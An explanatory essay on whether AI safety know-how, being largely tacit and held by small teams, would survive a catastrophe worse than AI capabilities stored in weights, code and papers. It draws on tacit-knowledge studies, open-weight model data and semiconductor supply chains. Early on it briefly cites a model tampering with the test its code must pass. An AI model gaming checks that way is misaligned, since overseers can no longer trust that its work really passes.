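# Whether AI safety know-how would survive a catastrophe as well as AI capabilities

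## What does the argument claim?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. People do this work at AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes, usually close to the people who are making AI systems more powerful. Many of those who worry about AI also worry about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that could kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone. Some people fear that the survivors of such a disaster would regain the ability to build powerful AI sooner than the ability to build it safely.

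A trained AI model is mostly a large file of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gets good at its task. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without knowing how it was trained. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and the word also refers to the work of making them able to do more. That work includes using more computers and data, and finding algorithmic insights, which are techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It can lag well behind capabilities. For example, a model may write excellent code and still tamper with the test that the code has to pass. Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. It takes some skill because a simple test can miss some of a model's abilities. AI safety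 includes alignment, evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and the organisational habits that prevent harm.

The worry is that safety know-how would be easier to lose than capabilities because of where each is kept. Copies of a model's weights can be stored on many disks in many countries. But the ability to tell whether an odd test result is a warning or a bug in the test may exist only in the heads of a dozen people who have spent years looking at such results. If half of them died and the rest had to grow food, it isn't clear that anything on the disks would bring that ability back.

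### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can store and copy without its authors, such as a paper, a program or a file of weights. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody could. People mostly learn it by working with those who have it. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009, a reissue of a book from the 1960s).

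The standard example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who tips to one side by an angle *a* has to steer into a curve on that side. The curve's radius should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed, so the curve should be wider at higher speeds and tighter for bigger tilts. Polanyi gave this rule in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) to point out that it is useless to a learner. Cyclists ride perfectly well without knowing the rule, or with a wrong one in mind. He thought much of science was like this. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and pictures and descriptions are not enough to teach them.

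Polanyi also held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start from. People in AI now call something close to this "research taste", the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth pursuing before the outcome is known. Polanyi even thought that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since a text is useless until somebody understands it. This last claim complicates any contrast between AI capabilities and AI safety, because if it is true, a paper on how to train a model is also useless without readers who have the right background. Capabilities and safety can then differ only in how much a competent stranger could do with the written record alone.

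There is some reason not to rely too heavily on Polanyi's philosophy. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how it served his politics. Polanyi feared state planning of science, and if the essential knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, then scientists had to run science themselves. Whether tacit knowledge makes a practical difference is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence concerns a laser.

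In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work above about half that pressure. The device, soon named the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, was fairly modest, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people there and at five laboratories in North America. None of them had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read by then. Apart from the Canadian originators, the laboratories in his study learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. He mapped twelve transfers of know-how, four of which involved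 someone going to work elsewhere for a while. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

Collins explained why a circuit diagram is not enough to build the laser in an interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode is too long and has too much inductance for the laser to work. Someone who has visited a working laboratory has seen the metal frame that holds the capacitor up near the electrode, and builds the same frame.

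The experts did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes at all. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

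Some of this was secrecy between rivals rather than tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and he was describing a policy. Collins also warned that his case suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and the work experimental. He accepted, too, that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. This may be the study's most important detail for recovery after a catastrophe, because it suggests that people with the right general training can sometimes replace a missing skill quite fast.

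Later on, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gave a definition that is easier to use than Polanyi's. Tacit knowledge, on this account, is whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He separated five kinds:

- concealed knowledge, which the expert keeps back or has no space to print;
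- mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask;
- ostensive knowledge, which one can convey by pointing or demonstrating but not in words or pictures;
- unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters;
- uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to form sentences in one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

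Some of the knowledge behind a skill is easier to save from a disaster than the rest. Money and a few months of writing would be enough to record much of the concealed knowledge, but experts can't write down habits they have never noticed.

The same paper describes a much longer delay than the laser case. A group in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and reported values of up to 400 million for the quality factor (Q), the standard measure of this. For about twenty years nobody in the West could match them. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. In June 1999, after another week together in Glasgow, they got a high value, and a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributed only part of the delay to missing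 tacit knowledge. Western physicists also doubted the Russian results, which gave them less reason to keep trying.

Tacit skills don't stay tacit for ever. Collins described several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine: contact makes hidden details obvious, scientists work out why a habit works, the skill spreads until many people have it, or someone builds a machine that does the hard part. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. Each laboratory once depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine. On nuclear weapons, his main subject, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes early failures more common and the work slower and more expensive. If that carries over to AI, the relevant comparison between safety and capabilities is recovery time, the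 time each field needs to get back to its earlier level after a catastrophe.

### The five steps

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. Capabilities are mostly codified. Weights, code and papers hold most of what people need in order to run today's models and to train others like them.
2. AI safety depends more on tacit knowledge than capabilities do.
3. That tacit knowledge sits in small teams.
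4. A catastrophe destroys or scatters teams more readily than it destroys all copies of a file.
5. So alignment has the longer recovery time, and for a while the survivors can build or run powerful AI without being able to make it safe.

Nobody seems to have published these steps as a single argument, so this version is assembled from parts. People who write about the collapse of civilisation have pointed out that alignment skill is largely tacit and that few people have it, but they have tended to add that the weights and code would perish too. Losing all of it would put society roughly back where it started. The fear here is of a lopsided loss, in which AI capabilities survive better than the knowledge of how to make them safe.

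The fourth step can hold even if people are no more fragile than disks. Suppose each person and each disk has a one in ten chance of surviving a disaster, independently of the others. If fifty disks each hold a copy of a file, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. If a team of ten needs at least five survivors to continue its work, the chance that it can continue is about 0.16 per cent. One surviving copy is enough to preserve the file, but one surviving team member may not be much use alone. In reality, the chances of survival are not independent. If a company keeps all the copies of its best model in a few closely guarded data centres, it might lose them all in one attack or one long power cut.

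Evidence could count against each step. The first would be doubtful if competent groups with the papers, code and weights regularly failed to train comparable models until they hired people from the original laboratory. The weights let a group run an old model but may do little to help it make a better one. Both tasks require chips and people who can make them.

The second step is hard to test because it is a comparison. The cleanest experiment would give newcomers the written record of some safety results and some capabilities results, then count how many of each they could reproduce without contacting anyone. If they did equally well on both, the step would fail. It would also fail gradually if evaluation became something a laboratory can simply install, as DNA copying did, or if AI models came to contain the missing know-how. Testing the third step largely means finding out how many people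 have the skills, how far apart they live, and how long an ordinary machine-learning engineer takes to learn them. If learning them takes only a few months, small teams are not much of a weakness.

Whether the fourth step holds depends largely on the disaster. A pandemic would leave the drives intact, but a war that targets data centres could destroy them. Years without electricity could also erase the data, since solid-state drives can begin to lose it after a few years without power. One way to check this step is to look at past scientific communities that lost their people but kept their libraries, or the reverse.

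The last step looks like the weakest, because it doesn't follow from the other four. Capabilities may have a slower bottleneck. If the survivors need twenty years to rebuild chip factories and ten to train a new generation of safety researchers, alignment recovers first, however much tacit knowledge died with the old teams. The two fields may also recover together. Some of the techniques that make models behave as intended are closely related to those that make them capable, so a society that rediscovers one could get much of the other. Surviving capabilities may even help alignment, since researchers need capable models to study. But a surviving model is also available to everyone else, including people with no interest in studying it.

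### How the debate developed

The discussion began around 2013, when some people working on alignment argued that slower economic growth would help their work. They thought capabilities work gains more from raw computing power and is easier to divide among many workers, while alignment needs a long series of insights, each building on the last. Slower growth would allow more time to reach those insights.

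This raises the question of whether a disaster, which slows everything, would help too. The natural reply is that a disaster would also change the kind of AI research people do. People find it easier to think about the long term when they feel safe, and frightened governments might make the field more military, centralised and short-sighted, which could bring dangerous AI sooner. But a catastrophe that spared the researchers might instead leave them more cautious, and if it brought strong leaders to power, a few rulers might be easier to convince of the risks than millions of voters. Both views were guesses, and nobody offered evidence that would settle the question.

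The longest early treatment is *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that mainly aims to reduce future suffering. The essay sets extinction aside and considers how a disaster would affect the survivors' politics. That focus is reasonable given the estimates it cites from a 2008 survey, in which the median respondent gave nuclear wars a 10 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The "compromise" in the title is a deal between parties with different values who each expect to do better than they would in a fight for total control, as Tomasik (2013) explains in a companion piece, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*.

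The essay's main concern is an arms race. Disasters make war more likely, and war tends to bring fast technological development, a willingness to take risks to be first, and hostility that rules out cooperation. Its historical example is the atomic bomb, which one country after another sought during a conflict. The essay also comes close to describing the lopsided loss. The author thought that survivors with our written knowledge would surely relearn how to build industry if they had the resources and organisation, and that military rivalry would push them to do it, but that democracy had no such push. This is an asymmetry between technology and the institutions that keep it in check, but it comes from competition and has nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

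On the other side of the ledger, the author allowed that a severe setback might slow technology down and give people more time to reflect on its risks. But slower technology could also mean slower growth in wisdom, worse monitoring and a poorer, angrier world, so the net effect was "very unclear". The essay is firm on one point. Even if catastrophes turned out to be good for the far future, nobody should support them, because so many people care deeply about preventing the immediate harm and there are better ways to improve the future that everyone can accept. (In a note from 2015 the author withdrew support for efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI, for reasons peculiar to an ethics that counts only suffering. The passage against supporting catastrophes stayed in.)

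In a later online exchange, one participant suggested that anyone certain that AI will soon kill everybody ought to want a nuclear war first, with the safety researchers moved to New Zealand so that they could carry on afterwards. Another participant replied that a war would only postpone the problem and would probably leave civilisation in a worse position to solve it. A further objection was that capabilities might jump forward all at once when people rebuilt computers. The participant who replied was still interested in the New Zealand idea without the war. That idea assumes something like steps 2 to 4, because protecting safety organisations against disasters makes sense only if their knowledge would not otherwise survive.

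More recent discussion has been about what a civilisation would carry into a second attempt if it collapsed after building very advanced AI. Replying to a pessimistic view, Matt Putz thought the survivors' descendants would at least know early on that their predecessors had got that far. He thought this alone would change how they governed the technology, and plausibly make the problem easier the second time. He also noted that if historians recovered a lot of old knowledge, the economy might grow much faster in the second run than it does today. By the 2013 reasoning, that would leave less time for alignment.

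## How much AI capability is held in weights, code and papers?

People recovering from a disaster might want to run an existing model, train another one as good, or build one better than any built before. The first step of the argument groups all three together as "capabilities". Stored files are nearly enough for running a model, a good start for training one, and much less useful for improving on the best.

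| Task | Public | Company secrets | Unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an existing model | Weights of open models, software to run them | Weights of the leading closed models, tricks for serving them cheaply | Little beyond ordinary engineering |
| Train another as good | Papers, training code, large datasets, a few complete recipes | The leading companies' data and training methods | How to notice and rescue a run that is going wrong |
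| Go beyond the best | Research published before the disaster | Unpublished results and failed experiments | Research taste, and how to combine many people's work in one model |

Using any of this also takes electricity and computers, and training a model takes far more of both than running one. Whether anyone could still make the chips is a separate question.

### Running an existing model

Anyone can download and run a model released with open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are neither. The companies keep the weights, and customers send requests to a server.

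As of early December 2026, the best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about three trillion weights. The company put them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4).

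Companies choose which test results to publicise, so a broader measure is more useful. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index designed for comparing models over time to find when a closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were similar. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months.

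If every closed model disappeared tomorrow, the world would lose a few months of progress by this measure. The true gap is probably wider. The companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and some open models learned partly from the outputs of closed ones (distillation). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general. But even a gap of a year or two would hardly matter to survivors who were decades behind in everything else.

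The files that hold a model's weights are not very big. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and its weights take up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. At that rate Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about six terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Running a model of that size is harder than storing it, because it takes a server with many AI chips. The smallest K2-Horizon model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone, but it is far weaker.

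Nobody seems to publish a count of how many copies of AI models exist, but downloads give some idea. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models by the end of July 2026, according to a Chinese summary of the site's own report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Of these, 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters made up 83 per cent of downloads, and those with over 100 billion only 1 per cent. The copies on ordinary people's computers are therefore mostly of weak models. Not every download leaves a lasting copy, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and people delete old models to free up space.

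On the other hand, people often make new models by adjusting old ones, and a full set of adjusted weights preserves most of the original. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to another Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adjusted, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, so companies in both countries hold versions of the same weights. But if the modified versions are all stored on Hugging Face's servers, they may be lost together.

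The companies behind closed models don't say how many copies they keep. They need enough to serve their customers but have good reason to limit the number, since anyone who steals a copy has the model. A war that hit data centres would therefore be more likely to destroy every copy of a closed model than of an open one.

The first step of the argument therefore holds up well for running a model. The weights and software are in files, and a competent programmer could work out how to use them. It is less certain for closed models, which are stored in few places, and for the largest open models, which few people could run.

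### Training another model as good

Training takes data, code, a lot of computing time, and people who can tell when something has gone wrong. Most companies that release weights withhold part of the recipe. In August 2026, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Releases that include the whole recipe tend to come from universities and non-profit groups, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2.

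K2-Horizon, which came out in November 2026, is one of the most complete public recipes for training a model so far. The release includes 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. It lacks some of the data for the later stages of training but includes the programs that generate it. The largest model came first or second on most programming and agent tests against four other open models from around the same time, but did worse on expert-level science. So there is a public recipe for a good model, though not for the best ones.

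The team also describes what went wrong during training. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, should fall smoothly as it trains, but sometimes it jumps. The usual remedy is to resume from the latest checkpoint. For the largest model, the team had to go back to an earlier one 40 times.

The worst stretch began near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. This kept happening until the team went back to step 196,000. The run then got stuck near step 200,520, where it resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past that point only after going back to step 200,000. An automatic monitor handles the restarts, but the team deliberately left it unable to break out of such a loop, so that repeated failures alert an engineer, who decides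 how far to go back.

Other lessons were about which test results to trust. Developers usually test their choices on small models because large runs are expensive. The K2 team compared three mixtures of training data this way and projected that the one that did best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of the three at 32 billion. The projected difference was only about two points, so choosing wrongly would not have ruined the model. In another run, an inexperienced developer might have stopped training when the score on a general knowledge test dropped by about 28 points, but the loss showed no sign of trouble and the score recovered by the next checkpoint.

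These lessons have now been partly written down or automated. A later team can read that a small step back may not be enough. The monitor does some of what an engineer once had to do by watching the loss, much like the machines that Collins described as taking over a difficult skill. But its thresholds are fixed numbers that suit one run and need resetting for another, and there is no formula for how far back an engineer should go. The K2 team also had experience from training an earlier model, K2-V2, and based the monitor on the one they used then.

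In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert gave figures for Tülu 3, a project he worked on to improve finished language models through further training. The work took over four months in 2024 and had more than twenty authors. The team evaluated about a thousand checkpoints, most of them from experimental runs. Lambert thought that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach once it was known, and that pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. This is one person's rule of thumb, but it suggests that a good written record saves most of the effort.

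People have also reproduced AI systems with much less than full instructions. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months using limited public information. And after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several other companies built their own within months. These cases resemble that of the laboratories that got a TEA laser working without help from its inventors. But the people who reproduced these systems were experts with working computers and colleagues to ask, and they still had to experiment. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can learn from what the leading companies have done.

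If some weights survived, a new team could start from them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is an older model, Kimi K3, with much more training. The team could also train a new model on a surviving model's outputs. Epoch AI thinks this method, called distillation, may reduce the computing power needed several-fold. But smaller distilled models perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

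### How much depends on company technique?

If the leading companies owe their position to secret methods, those methods could die with their staff. If they owe it to having more chips, there is less to lose. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

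ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀(*c*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, corrected for lucky guesses, and *c* is the amount of computation used to train the model. The term *δ* depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term *ν* depends on who made the model, and *ε* is the remainder for that particular model.

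They estimated *β* at 0.79, which means that ten times the computation would take a model from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. A developer with an advantage of *ν* does as well as if it had 10^(*ν*/*β*) times the computation. For Microsoft, *ν* is 1.41, so its methods were equivalent to about a 60-fold increase in computation compared with those of small developers. DeepSeek's were equivalent to a 2.3-fold increase. Progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase over the whole period.

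These are large factors, but the computation used for the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Scale therefore explained 77 per cent of the score of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent of the score of the best late one, GPT-4.5. The score rose by less than the extra computation alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

Scale matters less among smaller models. Across all 809 models, it explained only about a third of the variation in scores, while company technique explained about 14 per cent and differences between individual models explained nearly half. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of its computation as one near the bottom. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with company technique and shared progress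 contributing about equally. The reason is that a company with the most chips can raise its score by using more computation, but one that wants a small, cheap model has to find better methods.

The computation figures for many closed models are outsiders' estimates, though scale was still the biggest factor when these were left out. The study excluded reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, scale mattered less at the frontier but remained the biggest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the methods behind 2026 models.

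It is tempting to conclude that survivors would need chips and not much know-how. I doubt the study supports that.

The regression includes only models that were successfully trained, so it counts the skill of using 5,000 times more computation without wasting it as scale rather than technique. Know-how may also be worth more after a disaster than it is today, because survivors would be short of chips and so in the same position as the makers of small models, for whom technique matters most. A group that had to fall back on the methods of early 2023 would need 7.5 times the computation for the same score, even before counting the loss of any company's private methods.

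### Where the know-how is kept

Some of this know-how is in published papers, and the rest is scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect algorithmic insights from theft, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with twenty experts in AI and security. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, but insights turn up in code on researchers' computers, in documents, in conversations and in people's heads. The same training recipe may be in all of these places.

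Some insights fit into a few sentences, while a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The short ones can be just as valuable. For example, the attention mechanism in the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

The report is about theft, but much of it also applies to loss. An idea that leaks easily is likely to survive, because many people already know it. A large private system that only a few engineers understand is harder to steal but also easier to lose. The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is to divide up the knowledge so that fewer people and computers hold all of it. That would help against spies but leave fewer people who could rebuild the whole system. The report doesn't measure how much of an insight is in files and how much is in people's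 heads, so we can't tell from it how large this effect would be.

It does point out that a thief with only a training recipe needs computing power, data and good engineers to use it. A survivor would need the same.

An AI safety researcher who works outside the AI companies but often talks to their staff has tried to estimate how much insiders know that outsiders don't. The researcher guessed that full access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing everything public or semi-public about AI, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The median estimate from company employees who gave their own view was similar. The researcher thought the most important part of insiders' knowledge was how companies train their models to behave well and what goes wrong in that training, and that algorithms and model designs had historically been the least important part.

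This suggests that capabilities depend less on secrets than safety does, which would favour the argument. But the estimate was about information that helps AI go well, and a secret could be vital for training a model but useless for that purpose. Reading every document in a company also wouldn't give someone the practice of running its experiments. And the 2.5-month figure depends on the rest of the field continuing to publish, so after a disaster a missing secret might stay missing for much longer.

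The first step of the argument is therefore about half right when it comes to training another model as good. A few experienced engineers with a public recipe and enough chips could probably match a good open model, after some expensive mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested whether capable outsiders could do it from the files alone.

### Going beyond the best models

There are no instructions to follow for research that nobody has done yet. A new team can learn from the public record how far the field had got, but the record leaves out most of the experiments that failed, so the team may repeat them.

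The high pay of AI researchers suggests that they know things the papers leave out. Epoch AI describes companies with a lot of computing power paying huge sums for the best researchers, often poaching them from rivals. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year. At DeepSeek they earn between $100,000 and $200,000, which is about half as much after allowing for the cost of living.

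High pay doesn't prove that researchers' knowledge is tacit, because companies may be paying for general ability or to keep someone away from a competitor. When experiments are very expensive, slightly better judgement about which ones to run is worth a large salary. Epoch AI notes that many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. If researchers are productive mainly because of their chips, new researchers with enough chips might do as well as their predecessors.

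Lambert's account of how training teams work gives more direct evidence of unwritten skill. In the companies he describes, the core teams stay small, and he accepts that the best employees will have a lot of know-how that others lack. One skill that companies prize is managing a "yolo run", a large, risky training run that uses untested choices. Another is combining many people's improvements in a single model, which organisations can fail to do even when their small-scale research is good. Lambert thought that Google took longer than its main rivals to get this right, and that Meta was still trying when he wrote, despite its talent and resources. Both companies had the papers, chips and people but lacked a way of working together, which is hard to record in files.

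Weights, code and papers mostly wouldn't be enough for survivors to go beyond the best existing models, unless surviving AI systems could do the research themselves. Frontier capabilities research also depends on small groups of people, and a disaster that scattered safety researchers would probably scatter them too. But even without new advances, capabilities would still outlast safety know-how if survivors could run the models of 2026, which are already powerful, or train others like them, without knowing how to make them safe.

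## Could chip-making know-how be lost as well?

Survivors with every paper, program and file of weights would still need computers. The chips that train the leading models come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, whose staff know a great deal that isn't in the manuals. If that knowledge died with them, AI capabilities could take years to recover, however many hard drives survived. This is the strongest objection to the first step of the argument, because it implies that capabilities also depend on unwritten knowledge, as the argument says safety does.

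The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most of Nvidia's best AI chips. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 62 per cent. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, put its share of advanced capacity at over 90 per cent. The gap probably comes from different ideas of what counts as advanced. About 87 per cent of TSMC's 83,000 or so employees work in Taiwan. Few other companies come close. According to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could then make logic chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.)

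### Which steps depend on experience?

A factory builds chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in hundreds of steps. Some of the chips always come out faulty, and the share that work is called the yield. In the simplest textbook model, the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. Suppose a factory leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre. About 90 per cent of its phone chips, at one square centimetre each, will work, but only 45 per cent of its large AI chips, at eight. A less experienced factory with twice as many defects would still get 82 per cent of the phone chips but only 20 per cent of the AI chips. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged part, so real losses are smaller. Even so, AI chips are among the worst products for a beginner to attempt.

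Engineers raise the yield by tracing defects to particular steps and adjusting them, and this can go wrong even for the best companies. Mondschein, Welburn and Gonzales (2022) warn in *Securing the Microelectronics Supply Chain* that delays in tuning a production line can cause significant losses. In 2020 Intel was the world's largest chip company by revenue, but the yield of its 7-nanometre process was a year behind target, according to KrASIA's *Intel falls behind Asian rival TSMC in chip race*. Survivors working from documents would have much less to work with than Intel, which had money, equipment and thousands of experienced engineers.

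Lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer with light, are another weak point. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes practically all of them, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA. Yadav and Reason write in *Evaluating Taiwan's tactics to safeguard its...* that such machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them. ASML keeps teams of engineers beside TSMC's factories. TSMC therefore relies partly on the skill of another company's staff, and saving its own engineers would not be enough to preserve the know-how.

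Some bottlenecks have little to do with skill. BCG and SIA counted more than fifty points in the supply chain where one region had about 65 per cent or more of the world market. Factories etch some memory and logic chips with a gas called C4F6, which has three main suppliers. A factory that has calibrated its process for C4F6 can't switch to another gas. If one of those suppliers disappeared for good, one common type of memory might be in short supply for two or three years.

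How many people hold the essential knowledge is unclear. Yadav and Reason considered whether Taiwan could evacuate a crucial subset of TSMC's staff (then about 73,000) during an invasion. They thought this would work only if somebody could identify the people whom specialists elsewhere couldn't replace. But if an engineer's most useful habits have gone unnoticed, as in some of the cases Collins described, a manager wouldn't know to choose that engineer.

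### What happens when a company moves production?

TSMC has tried twice to move its know-how to the United States. In 1996 it set up WaferTech, a joint venture with three customers in Washington State. Patel and colleagues report that costs exceeded nearly every estimate and that relations between local managers and headquarters were strained. Operations took four years to settle down, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those in Taiwan. This is discouraging because TSMC owned the technology and could send any staff it liked.

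The second attempt, in Arizona, has gone better. The plant's head said in October 2024 that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan, and the plant began producing 4-nanometre chips at scale in early 2025. But Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had been making 4-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had already solved most of the problems. The Arizona plant also started mainly with chips of around 100 square millimetres, while a factory in Taiwan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 800 square millimetres. By the formula above, the smaller chips would have a much higher yield even if both factories worked equally well.

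The plant has also had a lot of help. TSMC brought over construction firms it had worked with in Taiwan for years, and it still relies largely on suppliers and engineers in Asia. Patel and colleagues think only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers are available to start a foreign factory, and that a proposed plant in the United Arab Emirates might have competed with Arizona for them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025) that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan before 2030.

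An accident at TSMC's Arizona factory shows what can go wrong when a company changes part of a working system. TSMC runs its own gas supply in Taiwan, but in Arizona it hired an outside company, Linde. After an outage at Linde's facility, impure gas got into the factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

Intel handles this kind of problem with a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers setting up a new factory reproduce the one where Intel developed the process, including the equipment, the settings and details that have no known effect on the chips. They aren't allowed to make their own improvements until the results match. Intel also sends staff to train at the original factory first. The policy makes sense only if the engineers don't fully know which details matter. By copying everything, they can pass on knowledge that nobody has put into words, much as visitors to a working TEA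 laser copied the metal frame that held up its capacitor.

Copying also leaves a very detailed record, which might survive a disaster and would help survivors more than a textbook would. But when the new factory's chips come out wrong, Intel's engineers can go back to the old factory and measure something they hadn't thought to measure before. Survivors couldn't do this if the old factory was gone, and they might not be able to buy the same equipment either.

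Arizona and Copy Exactly show that an existing organisation can move tacit knowledge in a few years. They don't show how long it would take to rebuild that knowledge after the organisation is gone, but Intel's trouble with its 7-nanometre process suggests it would take much longer.

### How long would it take to replace Taiwan's output?

Published estimates run from 20 months to 15 years or more. They differ so much largely because they measure different things.

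The 20-month figure appears in an online essay, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, as the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. The essay credits the figure to a report that it links but doesn't name, and doesn't explain how it was calculated. Catching up presumably means matching TSMC's technology, which Samsung and Intel might do fairly soon because they already make advanced chips. Matching its output would take longer. Before Samsung could make Nvidia's chips, for example, Nvidia would have to outbid Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and work through the early yield problems. Chipmakers would then have to build more factories to supply TSMC's other customers as well.

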